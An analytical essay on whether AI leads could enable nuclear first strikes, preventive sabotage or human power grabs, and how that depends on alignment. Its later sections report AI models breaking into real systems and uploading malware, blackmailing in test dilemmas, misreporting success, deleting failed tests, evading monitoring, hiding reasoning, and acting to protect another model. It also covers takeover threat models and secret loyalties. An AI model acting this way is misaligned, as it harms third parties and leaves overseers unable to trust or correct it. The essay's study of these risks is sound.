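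Destroying every weapon is difficult even for an attacker who rarely misses. If the attacker has an independent chance *p* of finding and destroying each of *n* hidden weapons, the chance of destroying them all is *p*^*n*.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 5 submarines | All of 100 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

A slightly better system can make a large difference here, but only to an attacker who is already close to perfect. The attacker also has no safe way to measure *p*, since the only full test is a real attack. Nor are the chances independent, because a decoy that works against the system once will probably work many times.

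Submarines are the hardest targets. AI could help find them by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect faint wakes on the surface. But seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A single submarine that escapes may carry up to 200 warheads. A defender can also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarine noises through underwater loudspeakers, and doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to do so. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

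Pimpale proposes that a country with a large lead use dense constellations of satellites to find submarines. Some satellites would carry radar, and others would carry lasers that can detect objects up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. One side can sometimes get well ahead, as happened in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Pimpale believes that by the 1980s it could track almost all of them. Winter-Levy says the advantage was never large enough for a completely successful first strike.

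Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look more vulnerable. Finding them means recognising patterns in huge numbers of images, which AI does well, and even a modest improvement could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to bomb. But the defences are cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, fake launchers and faster driving, which might work well against a rival with a small lead. These defences would not help in a surprise attack in peacetime, because Russia and China then keep their launchers parked at known bases, as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* In such an attack, the launchers' safety depends more on getting a warning than on whose AI is better.

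Nuclear command systems are hard to destroy because they have many parts; the American one consists of more than 150 systems. Some countries also have bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way to attack these systems and the hardest to assess. An attacker with a lead like Anthropic's with Mythos might delay a response, but could not safely rehearse on the real network. Even disabling the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order a counterstrike if the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead.

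An attacker that missed a few of its rival's nuclear weapons would need missile defence, which is currently very weak. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage only 11, with about a 63% chance of stopping them all. Russia and China have hundreds of missiles and can add decoys that cost less than interceptors. Aschenbrenner points to Israel and its allies, who reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 Iranian missiles. But long-range nuclear missiles are much faster, and if even 1% of a nuclear attack got through, it could destroy several cities.

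How many surviving weapons an attacker would accept is a political question. Many academics think that a first strike that destroys 90% of an enemy's weapons is no more useful than one that destroys none, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An elected president is unlikely to start a war expecting to lose two cities, but someone who has just seized power might care less about losing them.

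AI may also make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI could become a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection. A country slightly behind in AI could use such deception to protect its weapons, because it would only need to create enough doubt to deter an attacker.

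### What a large lead could pay for

Pimpale's argument challenges the view that only superhuman AI could be decisive, because he does not assume that either side has superhuman AI. In his scenario, AI does most programming and almost all routine office work, and either the United States or China has a significant lead. The leading country uses its AI to produce weapons and satellites much more cheaply.

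Pimpale's reasoning depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, building a shield is hopeless. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the rival can no longer afford to keep up. Pimpale thinks a superpower could then pay for about 100,000 interceptors in space.

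The evidence for such a large saving is thin. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. Even if AI did all this work for free, costs would fall only to about a half or a third of their current level. The price of an interceptor could fall 100-fold only if almost all of the manufacturing and parts became cheaper too. Some parts could become cheaper. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may be worth only a few thousand. But a country that builds 100,000 interceptors already spreads its design costs over so many units that automating the design would save little on each.

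Time is a bigger problem for a country with a small lead. Pimpale estimates that building what a first strike requires would take two to five years, and that the United States currently leads China in AI by seven months. If China reached the same level of AI seven months into the project, it would have at least 17 months to use it to build decoys, tunnels and extra missiles before the American system was ready. With the three-month lag that Raschka measured, China would have at least 21 months.

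Pimpale agrees that a smaller lead makes success less likely. He suspects that leads will grow, because labs now stay close in capability partly by hiring each other's researchers, which governments may stop once they treat AI as a military secret. He also assumes that the leader's better AI lets it respond to countermeasures faster than the rival can invent them.

His argument is more convincing for Russia, which has no strong AI industry and, he expects, will rely on open models several years behind the leading ones. But alliances may force an attacker to disarm several countries at once, and world domination would require disarming or deterring every nuclear power. China might still be able to stop an AI leader that could overcome Russia.

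A sudden improvement in software would be harder to notice than thousands of new satellites. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that better analysis of data the United States already collects could reveal where launchers are without any visible change, so the other side might not know it needed more nets and decoys. This may be the most plausible way for a short lead to matter in a nuclear confrontation. He thinks militaries would still be slow to use such software, because they have to test it and change their plans before they can rely on it in a nuclear war.

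### Sabotage and preventive attack

A country that expects to be disarmed in a few years has a reason to act now. Suppose it thinks the leader will dominate it with probability *d* if it does nothing, and that an attack on the leader's AI projects would prevent this with probability *s*. If *c* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation, as a fraction of the loss it would suffer from being dominated, it gains from attacking when

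*sd* > *c*.

A rival state that saw a 10% chance of being dominated by the leader, and a 50% chance that an attack would prevent this, would attack only if it expected to lose less than 5% as much from attacking as from being dominated. Secretly corrupting a training run might meet that condition, but bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would not. Sabotage is therefore likely to come long before war. Either may come too late if the leader has already trained the systems it needs.

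The value of *d* is a matter of belief. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a government may attack because it fears a decisive strategic advantage, even if none is technically possible. They report that a forthcoming study by Coates finds such an advantage unlikely. A company's boasts about its unreleased models could therefore provoke an attack without giving the company any real power.

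Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centres. Expecting this, no state would make such a bid. They argue that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so the great powers already deter each other in this way. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments tell each other which acts would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

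Under MAIM, rivals would stop a leader before its advantage became decisive, so they wouldn't need equally good AI. They would need only enough information to know when to act and some way to do damage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and that intelligence about a rival's AI would not be reliable enough to justify a war. A country that expected an attack might also race to finish first and then use its new systems to prevent the attack.

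Evidence from inside AI companies supports the critics' doubts about how much a state can know about a rival's AI progress. METR's researchers assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and even with the company's cooperation they were very unsure how to interpret what they saw. A foreign intelligence service would know much less, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. However, covert sabotage requires less certainty than a missile strike, because a mistake would do less harm.

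Open war over AI has some precedents in nuclear history, in proposals for preventive attacks that were never carried out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider a preventive war over AGI unlikely. A RAND paper with nearly the same title, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that the probability would be highest if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever got it first.

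Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from getting one. This weakens the view that rivals will soon catch up. A leader whose advantage would last only six months might use that time to destroy its competitors' data centres and extend its lead, though it would still face retaliation from any competitor with nuclear weapons. Stokes takes the idea of intervention seriously enough to recommend that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI.

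LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the winner of an AI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. It also argues that other countries will take great risks to preserve deterrence if AGI threatens it, whoever is ahead. This reasoning is sound for states that have nuclear weapons, but deterrence gives less protection to the many that don't, unless a nuclear ally would fight for them.

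Other proposals are meant to make attacks less tempting. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A public promise might be too easy to make to be believable, since the gains from breaking it could be enormous and a later president might not feel bound by it. They think restraint could still work if rivals are uncertain about American abilities and intentions, because it would only have to lower their fear enough to prevent a war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. In the formula, restraint lowers *d* and resilience lowers *s*. But a more resilient leader is also harder to stop if it turns out to want domination.

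### The dispute over a Chinese lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed by more. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", because such projects would take risks with alignment and, even if alignment succeeded, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

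Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called China second only to the United States in AI, and the country most likely to overtake it, in January. He put AI companies themselves next on his list of dangers.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger without showing how it would arise. A country can lead on AI benchmarks and trail in robotics, factories or cyber defence. A lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, works outside the laboratory and lasts beyond the next model release. Drones need minerals, parts, energy and trained units as well as AI. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that it would obey Beijing. This is unfair to the passage he quotes, in which Amodei considers the alignment risks first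 and asks about domination only if China avoids them.

The point about factories is stronger, but it only partly supports Bauschard's case. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones and could probably turn better drone software into large numbers of weapons faster than the United States. If Ding and Dafoe are right about industrial strength, a small lead in AI would be worth more to China than to a country that manufactures less, but most of the advantage would come from factories China already has. Even a vast fleet of drones would not eliminate the American submarines at sea, so Amodei's warning is more convincing for democracies without nuclear weapons or a dependable nuclear ally than for the United States.

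Amodei also sees a danger in rough parity. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, both would have good reason to keep going and nothing would stop them. Aschenbrenner similarly argues for a lead of two years instead of two months, since a country two months ahead would have no time to pause for safety. On this view, parity prevents either country from dominating the other but makes it more likely that one of them loses control of its AI.

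Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must stay ahead and already have a substantial lead in computing power. Its critics reply that trying to stay ahead is itself dangerous. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps that one country considers defensive look aggressive to another and lead to an arms race. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before their advantage became lasting. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could set back the leader's AI as well as its rivals'.

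## Does a successful power grab depend on solving alignment?

A usurper gains nothing from a lead unless the leading AI does what the usurper wants. One argument concludes from this that power grabs by people are a danger mainly in futures where alignment goes well:

1. A would-be usurper's rivals have AI of similar ability.
2. A small capability gap is not enough to overcome them.
3. Only superhuman AI that the rivals lack would be enough.
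4. Superhuman AI is hard to align, and a misaligned system would not leave its owner in power.
5. So people will seize power with AI only if someone has learned to align superhuman AI.

If a successful power grab depends on solving alignment, anyone who expects alignment to fail has little reason to worry about humans seizing power, because misaligned AI would take it instead.

The first step holds better for companies than for governments. The leading firms' public models are close in ability, but a court may be using tools a year old. The second step is well supported when a usurper faces nuclear-armed states, or when a company faces its own government. Anthropic's lead in AI hacking ability in spring 2026 gave it no power over the officials who later restricted its models. The second step is weaker for a president, who may not need a capability gap.

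The third step does not follow from the first two, because it assumes that only better AI could overcome rivals with similar AI. A president who got the army's machines to obey the president personally would overcome such rivals without better AI. Pimpale's scenario for a nuclear first strike is another possible exception, since the attacker has a long lead but no superhuman AI. The fourth step is a prediction about systems not yet released, so current models provide only indirect evidence.

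### Finnveden's version

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, defended a related view in an online forum discussion of the report. One reader had suggested that a human takeover could be the best available outcome if it were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevented one by ending the race to build AI.

Another reader worked out when making human takeover slightly more likely would be an improvement. If an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future and a human takeover destroys 10% of it, the chance of AI takeover has to be above 10%. This assumes that the extra human takeovers replace the other outcomes in proportion to how likely each was.

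Finnveden doubted that assumption. A usurper has to trust AI with the power grab and can't easily get people to supervise it, because most people oppose the plan. A misaligned AI would therefore have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. If the AI hands power to the usurper instead, alignment was probably working, and an AI takeover was unlikely in that future anyway. Human takeovers would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. For example, AI takeover might have a 30% chance overall but only a 5% chance in futures where AI is obedient enough to install a usurper. A human takeover would then reduce the future's value by 10% to avoid an average loss of 5%.

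He also thought that AI able to take over a country must already be very capable. If that country had a big lead, its new ruler could probably soon end the international race as well, which would remove another cause of AI takeover.

Another participant was not convinced, arguing that reckless competition between countries might continue after the coup. A human ruler might also be a convenient means for a misaligned system to take over a country, and the system might keep that ruler in place while it gathered more power. And if people had failed to prevent a coup that almost nobody wanted, they would probably have neglected basic alignment work too, including audits and security measures that protect against both coups and misalignment.

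The possibility of a human front affects how much a successful coup would tell anyone about alignment. Let *a* be the chance, before the coup, that the AI is aligned with the usurper. Let *h* be how likely a misaligned system is to install the usurper anyway, relative to an aligned one. After a successful coup, the chance that the AI is aligned is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

If the prior probability that alignment worked, *a*, is 50%, the probability after a successful coup depends on how often misaligned systems install usurpers. It rises to 100% if they never do, but only to 67% if they do so half as often as aligned systems. It stays at 50% if both do so equally often.

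An AI could rule through a human usurper, much as Pizarro ruled the Incas for months through their captured emperor. Paul Christiano described something similar in a public lecture in November 2026. He said that an AI system working against human control could "recruit human allies" and play people with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI, their government or a technology company was causing the trouble. A usurper with legal authority and some loyal soldiers would be an especially useful ally.

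Finnveden accepted that misaligned AI might use a ruler in this way, but thought the disagreement was partly about definitions. If the AI is almost certain to end up in control and the ruler wrongly believes they are in charge, one could call the coup an AI takeover from the start. He also conceded that a coup would not end a very tight international race, so that part of his argument fails when rivals are roughly equal.

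His version is also less convincing if taking control of a country requires less capable AI than he supposes. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A president with machine guards might take control of the country using AI no more capable than a competent soldier, and the obedience of those machines would be weak evidence that anyone could align superhuman AI.

In a report that Finnveden co-wrote, Forethought argues that there is a risk of coups "whether or not humans can successfully align AI to a desired goal". If alignment succeeds, someone could align AI to themselves instead of to society. If it fails and nobody notices, someone could attempt a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal. Such a coup "might well temporarily succeed", until the AI took power for itself. People are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned.

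### Two ways around parity

Whether the five-step argument works depends on how a usurper gets past rivals with similar AI.

A usurper could pull ahead of rivals by using AI to speed up AI research. If a company's systems improve much faster than its rivals can copy them, a lead of a few months could give the company superhuman AI while everyone else's stays near human level. The usurper would then depend entirely on a system that nobody could check or resist. If that system were misaligned, the usurper would lose control along with everyone else. In this case, a lasting human power grab does require aligned superhuman AI.

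A usurper could also take power even if rivals had similar AI, by commanding the machines that do the army's work or by hiding a loyalty to the usurper in the model that opponents use. The usurper's AI would have to do the work of soldiers, officials or spies, which people of ordinary ability do now. Near-human-level AI might therefore be enough, in which case the power grab would not depend on anyone having aligned superhuman AI.

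In April 2025, Forethought wrote that all of its risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than the systems of the time, and it assumed that this AI could control robots able to replace human soldiers. It did not claim that near-human-level AI would be enough for a power grab. Models have improved a great deal since then, but most soldiers are still human. Designing a secret loyalty and hiding it from auditors may also take more ability than a soldier's job does. Near-human-level AI seems most likely to be enough for a head of state whose army has already automated much of its work.

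The two routes can also happen in sequence. A president could use loyal near-human-level AI to seize control of the state, then use the state's chips to build superhuman AI. The coup would not depend on aligning superhuman AI, but staying in power afterwards might.

### Is alignment easy at human level and hard above it?

The distinction between the two routes matters most if near-human-level AI is fairly easy to align and superhuman AI is very hard to align. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic held roughly this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

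People can often check a weaker system's work and correct it when it fails. A system strong enough to overpower everyone has to be safe the first time it gets the chance to do so, even though all its earlier tests took place when people could still survive a failure. This difference between tests and reality does not always matter, just as a bridge that holds a row of loaded lorries during its inspection will usually hold ordinary traffic. It matters most if an AI deliberately behaves well until it is strong enough to win, because good test results would then not be evidence of what it will do later.

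If near-human-level AI exists for several years before superhuman AI, researchers can study it and use it to improve their alignment methods. They would have far less time to do this if an intelligence explosion took only a few months.

Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, warned in his November lectures of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. Field (2026) also covers the lectures in *'Sock puppets'*. Part of the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading.

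*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano said that better grading would help for the next few generations of models. But he gave each current approach, taken alone, no more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

Christiano's estimates are also consistent with humans using AI to seize power. He told Patel that, unless progress slows, there is a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He also puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). If a takeover requires AI that powerful, and both estimates rest on the same assumptions, AI would take over in about 30% of the cases where such AI exists within the year. In the other 70%, the AI might be waiting to act, or people might still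 control it, and some of those people might want to overthrow the government themselves.

### How reliably current models behave

Current models are closer to human level than to superhuman level, so evidence from them is mostly about whether alignment is easy at human level, and that evidence is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more examples lowered it to about 1%.

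Kutasov and colleagues found that training the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas of their own worked just as well with a twenty-eighth as much data. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader assessment, whereas training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Good alignment training can evidently carry over to new situations, but a high score on a test that resembles the training doesn't show that it has.

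Serious failures have continued in newer models. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

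Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, it took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, a large improvement, but they are still far from reliable.

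Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

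AI agents also misbehave in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted all the tests.

Such behaviour may become harder to catch. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

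Other results are more encouraging. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, apparently partly because they misunderstood what the tests were for. Tests can therefore make a model look less safe than it is.

AI can also do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is some evidence that methods developed on weaker systems can carry over to stronger ones, as Christiano's hope requires. But all ten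 problems already had public benchmarks, and superhuman AI will probably also fail in ways that nobody can measure yet.

None of these studies finds a boundary below which alignment is easy. Current models usually do what people ask, but they sometimes fail badly in ways their developers did not predict. Anthropic says its pre-release testing gave no warning of failures as severe as those in the hacking exercises. A usurper who relied on near-human-level AI would face the same risk.

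### How much obedience a usurper needs

A usurper may need much less than what researchers mean by solving alignment. In a coup that lasts a weekend, the AI has to follow orders only for that long, and what it would do with power five years later doesn't affect whether the government falls. A misaligned AI might cooperate for a weekend because the coup served its own aims. A president who removes checks on presidential power one by one needs usable AI for years, but can replace a system that causes trouble.

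The models that broke into real organisations' systems behaved in some ways as a usurper would want. They were reckless about harm, but Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise they were given. A usurper might also be able to deceive an AI system by telling it that a coup was only an exercise, since Mythos 5 kept attacking while writing that nothing was real.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model became much less likely to go ahead. A chief executive would struggle to persuade such a system that a coup was lawful, but a president could issue an official order, which might be enough if the system did not examine it closely.

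Unreliable AI is still a serious problem for a plotter. Suppose a coup involves 100 tasks, and the AI has an independent 2% chance of misreporting its success on each, about the rate that Zhang found in programming sessions. The chance of at least one false report is 87%. Most false reports would not matter, but one saying that loyal units had lost their communications could cause the coup to fail. Secrecy is even more fragile, because a single system that warned an outsider could expose the plot. In case studies of several developers' models, Anthropic found that some models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model.

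Good alignment could also make a usurper's task harder. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. A model that had fully absorbed these values should refuse to help with a coup, even if the head of the company asked. A usurper would need to change the training or get hold of a "helpful-only" model, one trained to assist with anything.

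In the forum discussion, one reader asked why companies made helpful-only models at all. Another participant agreed that companies could probably do without them by adapting a model for each safety test that required one and deleting that version afterwards. Alignment research makes it possible to give AI reliable goals, but someone trying to seize power benefits only if they have some say in those goals.

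### An illustrative probability tree

The probabilities below are invented to show how much the conclusion depends on a usurper's chance of success when rivals have similar AI, which nobody has measured. Suppose someone attempts a power grab with AI.

- With a 20% chance, accelerated research has given the usurper superhuman AI that nobody else has.
  - With a 50% chance, this AI is aligned with the usurper, and the attempt then succeeds 80% of the time.
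  - Otherwise the AI is misaligned and takes power for itself.
- With an 80% chance, rivals still have similar AI. The attempt then succeeds with probability *s*, through office, command or control of the rivals' own AI.

The chance that a person takes power is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.8*s*, or 0.08 + 0.8*s*. Only the first term, 0.08, depends on aligning superhuman AI.

| Chance of success under parity (*s*) | Chance that a person takes power | Share that depends on aligning superhuman AI |
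|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 100% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 91% |
| 5% | 12% | 67% |
| 10% | 16% | 50% |
| 20% | 24% | 33% |

The five-step argument treats *s* as zero. That is a good approximation if *s* is 1%, but if *s* is 10%, half of the successful power grabs don't depend on aligning superhuman AI. A modest *s* has a large effect because parity is four times as likely to hold as to break. For someone who expects an intelligence explosion and puts the chance of parity breaking at 50%, 89% of the risk would depend on alignment if *s* were 5%.

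The right value of *s* depends on who is attempting the power grab. Even 1% may be too high for a chief executive with a three-month lead in a democracy with human soldiers, while 20% may be too low for a president whose army is mostly machines that obey the president.

### Alignment work or work against power grabs

If *s* is close to zero, alignment deserves priority, because misaligned AI would defeat most usurpers who got far enough ahead to win. Rules about who controls superhuman AI would still have to be ready before anyone aligned it, since an intelligence explosion might leave only months to write them. If *s* is substantial, protection against power grabs has to be in place before armies and governments hand much of their work to AI, regardless of progress on alignment.

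The tree also shows that better alignment could make human power grabs more common. The next table sets *s* at 5% and compares two improvements. One raises the chance that superhuman AI is aligned with the usurper from 50% to 90%. The other halves usurpers' chances of success, both under parity and with aligned superhuman AI.

| Outcome of an attempt | No improvement | Better alignment | Better protection against usurpers |
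|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes power | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| A person takes power | 12% | 18.4% | 6% |
| Total harm if both are equally bad | 22 | 20.4 | 16 |
| Total harm if a human takeover is a tenth as bad | 11.2 | 3.8 | 10.6 |

Protection against usurpers helps much more than better alignment if human and AI takeovers are equally bad, but alignment helps more if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. The table somewhat favours protection because it leaves out AI takeovers without a human usurper. A company with no wish to seize power could still lose control of its AI, and better alignment would make that less likely. The table also assumes that a better-aligned AI obeys whoever holds it, which would not be true of a model that refused to help with coups.

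People disagree about whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking a human one would be. He thinks current models are kinder and more honest than most people, because training rewards kindness and honesty. People who seize power are more likely than others to be ruthless, and some are vengeful or sadistic.

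Davidson acknowledges that an AI takeover would also be a bad sign about the AI, since it would mean alignment had at least partly failed. But training that failed to make the AI accept human control might still have given it fairly good values. He is less confident about future systems, because more of their training will reward them for completing tasks and less for being kind. The break-ins that Anthropic assessed, in which models pursued a task in ways that harmed other people, make this a serious concern.

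Fortunately, much of the work reduces both dangers. Forethought compares a secret loyalty to scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals without anyone having intended it. An audit that looks for hidden goals could find either. In the forum discussion, one participant gave a list of other measures that would help with both:

- security that stops anyone from tampering with a model's weights
- safeguards that limit what AI systems can do
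- clear rules for AI in the government and the army
- probably, more openness about what AI can do and how companies use their computing power

The same participant argued that preventing power grabs would make an AI takeover less likely. A usurper might train AI to hide its loyalties and deceive auditors, put it into the army without proper safeguards, and carry out plans that only the AI understood. Companies and countries would also have less reason to race if winning could not give anyone personal control of the world.

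Merging all leading AI development into a single project might be an exception. The participant guessed that this would reduce the danger from misaligned AI, perhaps because the project would have no close rival to race. But it would also make a human takeover more likely, because there would be no rival developers whose AI could restrain a usurper.
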